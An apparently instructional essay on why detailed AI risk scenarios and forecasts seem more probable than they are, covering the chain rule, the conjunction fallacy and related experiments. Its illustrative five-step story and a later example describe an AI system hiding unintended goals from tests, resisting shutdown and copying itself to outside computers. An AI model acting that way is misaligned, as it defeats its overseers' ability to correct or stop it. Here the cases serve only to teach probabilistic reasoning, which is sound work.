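# How plausible step-by-step stories raise belief: AI risk arguments and forecasts written by language models

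## What a chain of plausible steps is worth

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often stories that start from the present and explain, event by event, how something large changes. These stories are persuasive because readers can check each event against the one before it and find little to object to. But a story can be convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, and psychologists have documented since the 1970s how easily people miss this. Analysts make the opposite mistake when they split an event into many stages and underestimate the probability of each, which can make almost anything look impossible. Both mistakes matter for language models, the AI systems that produce text, because these systems can write a detailed forecast and attach a probability to it in seconds.

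Consider a story in five steps:

1. An AI company builds a system that can run most of the company's research without human help.
2. Within a year, that system designs a much stronger successor.
3. The successor has goals that its makers did not intend, and the company's tests fail to reveal them.
4. The company releases the successor anyway, and governments and large firms come to depend on it.
5. The successor acts to keep people from shutting it down, and succeeds.

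If, for illustration, each of the five steps is 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. It is about twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true, even though each step is likely given the ones before it.

The five steps make up a *scenario*, one specific sequence of events leading to an outcome. The *outcome* is the end state, here an AI system that nobody can switch off. Other sequences might also lead to it. Each 80% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. The 33% is the *compounded probability*, the probability that every step happens.

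### The chain rule and the conjunction rule

The multiplication follows from the chain rule. For any events A1 to An,

P(A1 and A2 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(An given A1 and … and An−1)

Tsitsiklis (2013), in the MIT lecture course *Probabilistic Systems Analysis and Applied Probability*, explains the multiplication rule by counting. If the world were run many times, A1 would happen in some fraction of the runs, A2 in some fraction of those, and A3 in some fraction of the runs that had both. Multiplying the three fractions gives the share of all runs in which all three events happen.

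The counting also shows why the later factors must be conditional. The runs without A1 have already been excluded when A2 is counted, so the frequency of A2 across all runs doesn't matter. In the lecture's example, a radar watches a patch of sky where a plane is present 5% of the time. The radar registers a blip 99% of the time when there is a plane and 10% of the time when there is none, so it registers a blip 14.45% of the time overall. The probability of a plane and a blip together is 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95%. Someone who multiplied by the overall blip rate instead would get 0.7%, about a seventh of the right answer. The same mistake can also make the answer too high. The probability of a plane and a blank screen together is 0.05%, but multiplying by the overall rate of blank screens would give 4.3%, more than eighty times too high.

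AI stories are mostly like the plane and the blip, in that earlier steps make later ones more likely. If a company has let one AI system design another in under a year, it is probably in a hurry, so its tests are more likely to miss something. An analyst who estimates the probability of step 3 from today's conditions, without assuming that steps 1 and 2 have happened, will give too low a number. This mistake is one part of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by multiplying the underestimated probabilities of many stages.

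Even when the conditional probabilities are correct, each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less likely. Ten steps at 80% each give a total probability of about 11%, and twenty give about 1%. For a ten-step scenario to be more likely than not, its steps need to average roughly 93%.

A weaker rule, the *conjunction rule*, needs no multiplication. Under it, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone, because A happens in every possible world where both happen, and so does B. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that the rule holds whether or not the two events are independent, and that it also holds in several non-standard theories of uncertainty that drop other parts of the probability calculus. So a person who breaks it can't easily defend themselves by appealing to a different philosophy of probability.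 When the rule is applied to a scenario, the whole chain is at most as likely as its least likely step.

### A scenario and its outcome

The 33% in the example belongs to the scenario. The outcome must be at least that likely, and could be much more so, since the system in the story might become impossible to switch off in some way that skips step 2 or step 4. To get from one to the other takes the *law of total probability*. If A1 to An are mutually exclusive possibilities that between them cover everything that could happen, then for any outcome B,

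P(B) = P(A1) × P(B given A1) + … + P(An) × P(B given An)

This is an average of the outcome's probability in each possible world, weighted by how likely that world is. The radar's overall blip rate was the same kind of average, 0.05 × 0.99 for the worlds with a plane plus 0.95 × 0.10 for the worlds without. In the AI story, either all five steps happen (33%) and the outcome follows, or the scenario breaks down somewhere (67%). If the outcome still has a 30% chance of happening another way in the second case, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the story is unlikely and that its outcome is more likely than not.

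An outcome can be much more likely than any one story about how it happens. If an outcome has twenty mutually exclusive routes to it, each 2% likely, the outcome is 40% likely. A critic could correctly call each of the twenty stories far-fetched, but would be badly wrong to conclude that the outcome is far-fetched too. The 40% figure depends on the routes excluding one another. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 33%, and if all twenty were versions of the same route, it would be 2%.

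People who work on catastrophic risk call a risk model *conjunctive* if the disaster requires several conditions to hold together, and *disjunctive* if any of several routes can lead to it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Joseph Carlsmith's AI risk model, in which six conditions must all be true, as conjunctive, and Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough, as disjunctive. Both are simplifications, as the entry notes, and real disasters tend to mix the two structures.

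Tversky and Kahneman argue that judging probability by telling stories favours an outcome produced by a run of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a careful plan's success seems more likely than its equally probable failure, because no single way of failing makes as plausible a story as the success does.

People can also mistake evidence for an outcome for evidence of a particular story about how it happens. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone captivated by a theory that universes reproduce through black holes, and that they have evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture those black holes. Arguments that universes reproduce support only that claim, and the parts about black holes and civilisations each need their own support. A reader commenting on the essay objected that authors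 of detailed futures seldom mean that exactly this will happen. They mean that something like it will, and they use particulars because many people find abstractions hard to follow. The commenter conceded that some readers may take the invented details for the substance. The objection seems to describe fairly what many authors intend, but "something like this" is a different claim that covers many scenarios, and nobody can estimate its probability until the author says which scenarios count.

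Dates raise the same problem. A *modal* forecast gives the single most likely date, and a *median* forecast gives the date with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 15% chance of happening in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in each of the next two years, with the other half spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2028 and the median is the end of 2032. A story set in 2028 uses the forecaster's best single guess, but is at most 15% likely because of its date alone. Values near the peak of a distribution can also seem more representative than a wider range that is more probable. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about the weight of women at Stanford, 68% of one group thought "between 124 and 125 pounds" more representative than "more than 135 pounds", while 78% of another group said that more women fell in the heavier range.

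### Three different errors

Complaints that a story is "too persuasive" run together three mistakes, which call for different tests.

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B. A reader commits it by giving the five-step story a probability of 45% but giving step 4, when asked about it separately, only 40%. The story includes step 4, so it can't be more probable than that step, whatever the reader believes about AI. In the Linda problem, the textbook demonstration of the fallacy, most people rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

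The *product error* is rating a chain as more probable than the product of one's own conditional probabilities for its steps. A reader who gives each of five steps 80%, conditional on the earlier ones, should give the whole story about 33%. Giving it 60% obeys the conjunction rule, since 60 is less than 80, but is still nearly double the right answer. Anyone who commits the conjunction fallacy also breaks the chain rule, but many people break the chain rule without committing the fallacy. The product error is also harder to detect, because it requires numbers for each step and for the whole story, while a ranking of events by probability is enough to reveal the fallacy.

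Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured both errors in the same people, using material with almost no story. Most participants saw sets of three spinners, discs with an arrow and a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would land in the black. One group got the three probabilities as percentages instead. Across twelve sets, 77.7% of participants rated the joint event above its least likely part at least once. Participants who made this error on no more than two sets gave much better estimates, but when the true joint probability was 0.002, their average estimate was still at least five times too high. Their estimates were about ten times as high for sets with a true probability of 0.125 as for sets at 0.002, although the true ratio is about sixty.

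Participants judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of the error came from combining the probabilities. Because the spinners were independent, confusing conditional with unconditional probabilities could not have caused it. The same participants erred in the other direction when asked for the chance that at least one of the twelve sets would come up all black. Every group's answer was lower than its own estimates for the separate sets implied. Fischhoff cautions that these last answers are only rough signs of understanding, because the mental arithmetic is hard. Still, people who judge the future by stories could make both errors, overestimating the chance that every event in a story happens and underestimating the chance that at least one of several events does.

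Both errors are failures of *coherence*, which requires a set of stated probabilities to follow the rules of probability. *Calibration* requires stated probabilities to match how often the events happen, so that things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Coherence is easier to achieve. A forecaster who gives ten steps 99% each and the whole chain 90% is coherent but may be badly overconfident, and it takes a long record of forecasts to find out.

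The third mistake, the *story error*, is believing more in an outcome after reading a story that brought no new evidence. Suppose a reader gives the outcome a 20% probability on Monday, reads the five-step story on Tuesday, and gives it 35% on Wednesday, having learned nothing about AI in between. The mistake is the increase from 20% to 35%. Wednesday's probabilities may still be coherent with one another, and an examiner who saw only those would not find the mistake.

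### When a story should raise belief

A story can give readers good reason to change their minds if it contains facts they did not know, such as that companies already let AI systems run experiments unsupervised. The author's choice of story can also be evidence, if a well-informed author would have been less likely to write it in a world where the outcome was not coming. But if the author was commissioned to write a plausible account of the outcome, the story's existence is not evidence, because the author would have written one either way.

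A harder case is a story that contains no new facts but shows the reader a route they had never considered. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but grant that they can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Philosophers call becoming aware of new possibilities awareness growth. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, treats it as plainly rational and perhaps a form of learning, and lists conversations with friends and idle speculation among its ordinary sources. Awareness growth fits awkwardly into the standard Bayesian account, in which a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and, when the person learns something, change to the probabilities conditional on it. A new idea rules nothing out, so there is no obvious fact to condition on.

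One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Suppose the reader's 20% for the outcome included 5% for ways nobody had yet described to them. If the story describes a route that deserves 5%, and the reader can think of no others that might still be hidden, that 5% moves from the reserve to the route and the total stays at 20%. The total should rise only by the amount that the new route and any still undiscovered together exceed the original 5%. The usual objection is that nobody has a principled way to decide how large the reserve should be. De Canson reports that this has led many philosophers to give up the standard account, and argues that they were wrong to, because becoming aware of a possibility means dividing more finely what one already allowed for.

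Reverse Bayesianism, which Aronowitz describes in *The Problem of New Theories*, is the most prominent proposal for a reader who kept no probability in reserve for overlooked possibilities. The reader makes room for the new possibility and keeps the ratios among the old ones the same. If a new route to the outcome gets 5%, the old possibilities shrink to 95% of their former probability, and the outcome goes from 20% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%. The rise is smaller than the probability of the route. On this view, a story about a 5% route cannot justify a jump to 35%, however vivid it is. By the same reasoning, a story about an overlooked way for the outcome to *fail* should lower belief in it.

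Aronowitz also reports an objection to keeping the ratios fixed, from the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. A person finds pears in the fridge and at first thinks a roommate went shopping, then realizes the pears might come from a farm. Since the roommate only ever uses a big supermarket, this new possibility changes how likely the old explanations are relative to each other. Similarly, a story in which an AI system copies itself to outside computers before anyone orders a shutdown adds a new route to the outcome, and it may also make the reader doubt every other forecast that relied on a shutdown order working. Belief in the outcome could then reasonably rise by more than the probability of the new route, but the reader should be able to name the old assumption they now doubt.

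## How an added cause or detail raises judged probability

Much of what psychologists know about how a story's details change belief goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, which draws on dozens of problems and more than 3,000 participants. Some problems add a detail that fits a person, and others add a possible cause of an event. Stories about the future mostly add causes. Researchers have argued longest over a problem about a person, but those arguments also affect how far the forecasting results can be trusted.

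### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave people a description of a woman named Linda and asked them to rank eight statements about her present life by probability. In the description, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. One statement was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the second statement as more probable than the first. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

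When other students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group, their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the average probability ranks. This kind of fit is called *representativeness*, and the paper's explanation is that people judge it in place of probability, often without noticing. They are right that a feminist bank teller fits the description better than a bank teller does, but wrong to use the better fit as an estimate of probability. When the experimenters left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

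Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to correct themselves once they saw both statements together, and tried increasingly plain versions when they didn't. When shown only the two statements, 85% of 142 students still chose the feminist bank teller. The figure was 57% when the shorter statement included "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 56% when people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10. Another group read an argument for each answer: that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was more convincing to 65% of them. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version with the two statements side by side, but 36% still made the error.

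People who knew the subject matter also made this error. The experimenters asked 103 practising physicians to read about patients and rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for which shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very untypical one. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above partial paralysis alone.

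### When the added detail is a cause

In April 1982, 245 students at the University of British Columbia judged how likely various events were to happen in 1983. For each event, half saw the outcome alone and half saw it with a possible cause. In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did the same with other events.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
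|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries completely suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption drops by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption drops by 30%: 0.36% |

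In every pair the longer story got the higher figure, though it can't be more probable than the outcome it contains. People marked one of nine categories, which ran from "less than 0.01%" through 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% to "50% or more", and the table gives the geometric means of their marks. Each step on this scale multiplies the probability by between two and ten, so an ordinary average would depend mostly on the few highest marks. A geometric mean averages logarithms, which reduces their influence. If nine forecasters marked 0.1% and a tenth marked 10%, the geometric mean would be 0.16% and the ordinary average 1.09%.

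The 0.14% and 0.47% figures show that forecasters who read about Poland tended to mark a category roughly one step higher, since 0.1% and 0.5% are neighbours on the scale. They are poor evidence that the invasion made the break seem 3.4 times as likely, because nobody could mark a value between those two. It is safer to conclude that the groups differed, because Tversky and Kahneman tested the differences by ranking the answers, which uses only the order of the categories. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for Poland or the flood less than one time in a hundred.

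No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The experiment therefore can't show which group was further from a sensible answer. The people who read about Poland may have overestimated the probability because the story was convincing, or the people who read only about the break may have underestimated it because they couldn't think of how it would happen, or both. The oil pair is weak evidence for the second explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that its gap was smaller than Poland's because a big drop in oil consumption makes people think of high prices anyway, so mentioning the prices added little.

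In a problem about heart attacks, students' answers depended on the link between two events as well as on how likely each was. The problem describes a health survey that includes Mr F., picked at random from adult men in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Other students read about two unrelated men and compared the probability that Mr F. had had a heart attack with the probability that he had had one and Mr G. was over 55. The chance that a random man is over 55 is the same in both versions, but Mr G.'s age has no bearing on Mr F.'s heart. The error rate in the second version fell to 29%. The link between age and illness seems to account for about half of the errors, and the rest must have some other source.

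Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about John P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation. One group's list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". The other group's list added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The motive excludes killings in revenge or self-defence, so it can only make the conclusion less probable. But 50% of the students who read the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who didn't. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a motive or cause tends to raise belief in an act when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind when people hear of the act alone.

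A story about AI raises belief most when it supplies a reason the reader hadn't thought of, which is also when the reader has most to learn from it. The experiments show that people gave the longer story too high a probability relative to the shorter one, but they don't establish how much someone who read both should have raised their belief in the outcome.

### Competing explanations

Resemblance to a stereotype explains the Linda answers, but there is no stereotype of a diplomatic break. For causes, Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations quite likely. That conditional probability then acts as an anchor, a starting number that pulls the final answer towards it. They checked whether people were misreading the question as a conditional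 one. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, the students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group, asked what percentage of men over 55 had had one, averaged 59%. If the first group had been answering the conditional question, the two averages would have been about equal. The lower average is consistent with anchoring, which would be expected to leave answers below the conditional probability.

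If this is right, a reader may judge a five-step story by how well each step follows from the last. When each step has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a 33% chance, but the reader's estimate may be closer to 80%. This extrapolates from forecasting problems that joined only two events.

A simpler explanation is that people average the likelihoods of the two parts. Linda seems unlikely to be a bank teller but likely to be a feminist, so people rate the combination somewhere in between, above bank teller alone. In an older study, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky also explains this result by averaging, with the plausible cut making up for the implausible support.

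Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it. Tversky and Kahneman described Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and asked students to rank what he might do in his next race. The outcomes included a mile under 4 minutes, a second half-mile under 1 minute 55 seconds, and both together. Of 96 students, 76% ranked the pair above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. A fast second half explains a fast mile, and a fast mile suggests a fast second half, so each made the other more believable. Averaging also can't explain why people rated "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less probable than either part. That rating is correct, but an average is never lower than both of its numbers.

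A more recent rival explanation is that people judge *inductive confirmation*, meaning how much the evidence raises a claim's probability, instead of how probable the claim ends up being. Tentori (2020), in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, describes experiments that separate the two. Participants learned that a person called O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Participants thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since nearly everyone owns one, but the degree supports only the lessons. Of the people who wrongly chose one of the pairs, 83% chose the one with music lessons. Averaging, like theories that attribute the fallacy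 to random error, implies that more people would choose the umbrella. Tentori also reports that people judge how strongly evidence supports a claim more accurately, and more consistently from one week to the next, than they judge the claim's probability.

Two later studies make the case less clear. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, point out that the violin degree also makes music lessons relevant to the conversation, while the umbrella is irrelevant. When they made the added claim relevant without changing its probability or support, more people made the error. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, had 80 people estimate probabilities in five problems and rate how strongly the evidence supported each added claim. In the three problems with personal descriptions, including Linda, people who saw stronger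 support were no more likely to commit the fallacy. In the two problems where one event supports the other, including the heart attacks, the results were mixed. But every added claim in this study had good support, whereas the violin experiment compared strong support with almost none. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that the error grows steadily with support, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the error requires some support.

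Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people judge how well the statements *explain* what they have been told. They propose testing this with a causal chain. People would be told that an egg has hatched, then asked whether it is more probable that a hen brooded on it, or that the egg was fertilised and a hen brooded on it. Trpin and Hartmann expect most people to choose the longer answer, whereas the confirmation account predicts no such tendency. They have not run the experiment, and the example needs improvement because every egg that hatches was fertilised, so the two answers are equally probable. A better chain would be worth testing, because a scenario is also a chain in which each step brings about the next.

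Researchers still disagree about what causes the conjunction fallacy, and Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) call its cognitive roots unclear in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*. The disagreement matters less for readers of scenarios, because on all of these accounts except averaging and random error, a detail raises belief when it connects with the rest of the story, and an unrelated detail does so much less or not at all.

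### Whether people misread the question

Critics have said since the 1980s that participants may have misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist because "feminist bank teller" was on the same list. Some probably did, since the "whether or not" wording lowered the error rate. But 60 of the 62 physicians who were asked said they had taken a symptom to be one of several the patient might have, not the only one. Tentori reports that when experimenters listed "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, which removed the reason for the misreading, the error became rarer but most people still made it. The forecasting results avoid the problem because, as Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each forecaster saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the diplomatic break to mean a break without an invasion.

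People may also misread "probable", since in ordinary speech it can mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman therefore offered students a bet that didn't use the word. Students picked a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it has a larger share of green and so looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

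Even the word "and" is ambiguous, because "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is either. One team told people that a bet would pay only if both events happened, and the error persisted. Tentori concludes that the first published rates were somewhat inflated, but that a suitable, carefully worded problem can still produce the error in more than half of judgments. Fisk and colleagues found lower rates, between 33% and 44% in all five of their problems, when they asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each event and for the pair. Tversky and Kahneman say that they built their problems to bring out the error, so their rates don't show how common it is in everyday judgment.

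Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that people who answer the Linda question "wrongly" break no law of probability on the frequentist view, which he describes as dominant among statisticians. On that view, a probability is how often something happens in a long series, so the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning. He adds that the error largely disappears when the question is about frequencies. In experiments by Klaus Fiedler, 91% and 83% of participants broke the conjunction rule when they ranked statements about Linda. The rate was 22% when participants estimated how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 17% when the group size was not 100.

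The philosophical half of this objection doesn't help a forecaster. A Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983 could happen only once, and so could any particular AI scenario. Someone who thinks such events have no probabilities can't forecast them, even though they also can't commit the conjunction fallacy about them. Anyone who bets on the longer story instead of the outcome alone, at the same stakes, can't win more and may win less, whatever they take probability to be.

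The experimental half is stronger, and led to a joint study in 2001 by Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, a critic of the fallacy, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study's main design with 1,032 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person made only one estimate. On average, people estimated that 9.9 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, while others estimated that 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists". The average was 19.6 when the wording was changed to "bank tellers and are feminists", which makes it harder to read "and" as "or".

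A second description, of James, the rebellious son of artists, did not produce this effect. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. The description seems to have been weaker, since participants thought 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. It also seemed less far-fetched for James to be a Republican than for Linda to be a bank teller. The Linda result is solid, but adding a fitting detail doesn't always raise the estimate.

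The replication doesn't contradict Fiedler's results, because participants in the two studies answered different sets of questions. Fiedler's participants estimated both groups, and counting the same 100 women twice makes it fairly obvious that one group contains the other. In the replication, nobody could compare the two numbers, and the average was nearly twice as high as it should have been even though participants gave counts.

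Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, object that people hearing about Linda assume there is more to learn about her. Learning that she is a bank teller would make them revise their whole picture of her, while learning that she is a feminist bank teller would surprise them less. They argue that the conjunction rule doesn't apply to judgments of this sort. To test this, they told some students that Linda was a random record a computer filter had pulled from a database, so that there was no hidden person to wonder about. The error rate was 39%, against 64% for students who read an ordinary description. Some of those who still made the error said they had been looking for the closest match to a real person.

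This is good evidence about what people are doing, but it doesn't make their answers correct as probabilities. New facts can change what someone believes about Linda, but every feminist bank teller is still a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be both than to be a bank teller. Adding a detail can raise Maguire and colleagues' own measure, which rates an event as more likely the less it would surprise the observer. Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise. It is more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than that she lost it and won the match, but it would be absurd to bet on the second event instead of the first. Maguire and colleagues reply that people don't bet against someone who may know more than they do. That may be why participants don't think about Linda as a gambler would, but a forecaster whose numbers will guide a decision is in the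 gambler's position.

A less probable claim can also be more useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to come true than one of 3% to 12%, but it is more informative. Tversky and Kahneman accept that speakers should trade some probability for content, and suggest that this habit makes the conjunction rule harder to see. They doubt that it explains the conjunction fallacy, which also appears in bets and numerical estimates. Scenario writers can fairly add detail for the same reason, as long as nobody mistakes the gain in usefulness for a gain in probability.

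### What reduces the error

Some small changes to a question make this error much less common. When students were asked for percentages in the heart-attack problem, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 31% when Tversky and Kahneman began by asking what percentage of the men were over 55, to 25% when they asked instead for counts out of 100 men, and to 11% when they made both changes. Their explanation is that counting makes people picture individual men, some of whom belong to both groups, which makes the overlap easy to see.

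These remedies work on people who estimate the outcome and the longer story together, but someone who reads a published scenario usually sees only the scenario. *Burdensome Details* asks what the forecasters in Istanbul could have done, when none of them knew there was a comparison to fail. Yudkowsky answers that the word "and" should have alarmed them. He recommends treating each detail as a burden on the story, asking "How do we know this detail?", and cutting the probability accordingly. If someone describes an arms race that begins when China breaks a treaty, the reader should ask how the author knows it will be China. He also suggests adding up improbabilities instead of averaging them. A claim with a probability of one half adds one bit and one with a probability of one sixteenth adds four, for a total of five bits, or one chance in 32. This is the chain rule in logarithms, so the probability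 used for each later claim is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

For the Polish story, Yudkowsky proposes a penalty of at least a factor of four, which would have brought 0.47% down to about 0.12%, just below the other group's 0.14%. But no fixed penalty can be right for every detail. By the chain rule, the right one here depends on how likely a break in relations would be to come with an invasion. A forecaster who put that chance at one in four should have put the whole story at 0.035% if they trusted the 0.14% for the break, or raised the break to about 1.9% if they trusted the 0.47% for the whole story. The chain rule doesn't determine which number to trust. Yudkowsky also advises the forecasters who saw only the outcome to think of reasons the two countries might break off relations, because the question covers a break for any reason.

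## How imagining an outcome or listing its causes changes belief in it

Thinking of reasons why something might happen, as Yudkowsky advised the forecasters in Istanbul to do, can correct an estimate that was too low. But it can also raise people's belief when they have learned nothing new. Listing an outcome's causes often raises belief too, although psychologists have found several kinds of list that lower it.

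### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than the others did, although the exercise gave them no information about the race. A second experiment, with 93 students, had mixed results. Students who imagined a good season for the college football team that had won the last championship were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation than students who imagined a bad season, but imagining made no such difference to their predictions of the team's record.

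Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because it creates causal connections. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes one of the first such studies, in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical. Carroll's results suggest that imagining an event is enough to have this effect. He attributes it to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event to be more likely the more easily it comes to mind.

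Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of these studies, proposes a different explanation. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they look for facts that fit, interpret other facts in its favour and neglect the alternatives. Some of the resulting confidence remains when they later judge whether the outcome will happen. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true will make them more confident in it. Reading a scenario written as a history of the future is probably such a task, because readers have to accept each event to follow the next.

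The two explanations are hard to separate, since both imply that people are thinking mainly of evidence for the imagined outcome when they judge its likelihood. One result fits availability better. In *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), Biswas, Keller and Burman report that people who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than people who didn't. But past some point, the effect reversed as people imagined more reasons. Biswas and colleagues attribute the reversal to reasons becoming harder to find, which people take as a sign that failure is unlikely.

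Going over the same story repeatedly can also make it more believable. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then randomly combined these into sets of one person, one place and one object. The students used the sets to imagine 90 encounters that might happen to them in the next five years. A third had to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of the encounters three more times. After a short break, they went through all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5.

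| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases for positive and negative events were statistically reliable, but the small increase for neutral events was not. At first the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, which was sensible, as the 15 who were asked expected only 18% of their experiences over the next five years to be negative. By the fourth time they imagined the events, this difference in plausibility had disappeared. A later study of brain activity, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found that people rated frequently imagined events as more plausible.

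These were ratings of plausibility, which Szpunar and Schacter chose because they feared that likelihood estimates for such odd encounters would all be close to zero. The study therefore doesn't show how much repetition would change a forecaster's probability. People who retell the same AI catastrophe professionally still have reason to be cautious, because their stories are emotional and they repeat them far more than four times. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease of imagining (0.42) and detail (0.38). Reported detail increased even though the experimenters had told the students not to add any.

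The best-tested remedy is to explain a different outcome as well. Earlier research had shown that explaining the *opposite* outcome reduces the effect. Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that explaining other alternatives also works, as long as people find them plausible. For example, someone who has explained why a struggling pupil might improve in a new class could then explain why the pupil's work might stay the same, rather than why it might get worse. After giving a second explanation, people also considered outcomes that nobody had mentioned to them. A reader of a scenario could therefore write out another future in comparable detail, which need not be one where everything goes well.

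### Support theory

In the standard theory, an event has the same probability however someone describes it. Tversky and Koehler drop this assumption in *Support Theory* (1994), which tries to predict the judgments people actually make. In support theory, people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, which the theory calls hypotheses. Someone who judges a hypothesis H against its alternative A first gauges the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. This strength is the hypothesis's *support*, s. The judged probability is H's share of the total:

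P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

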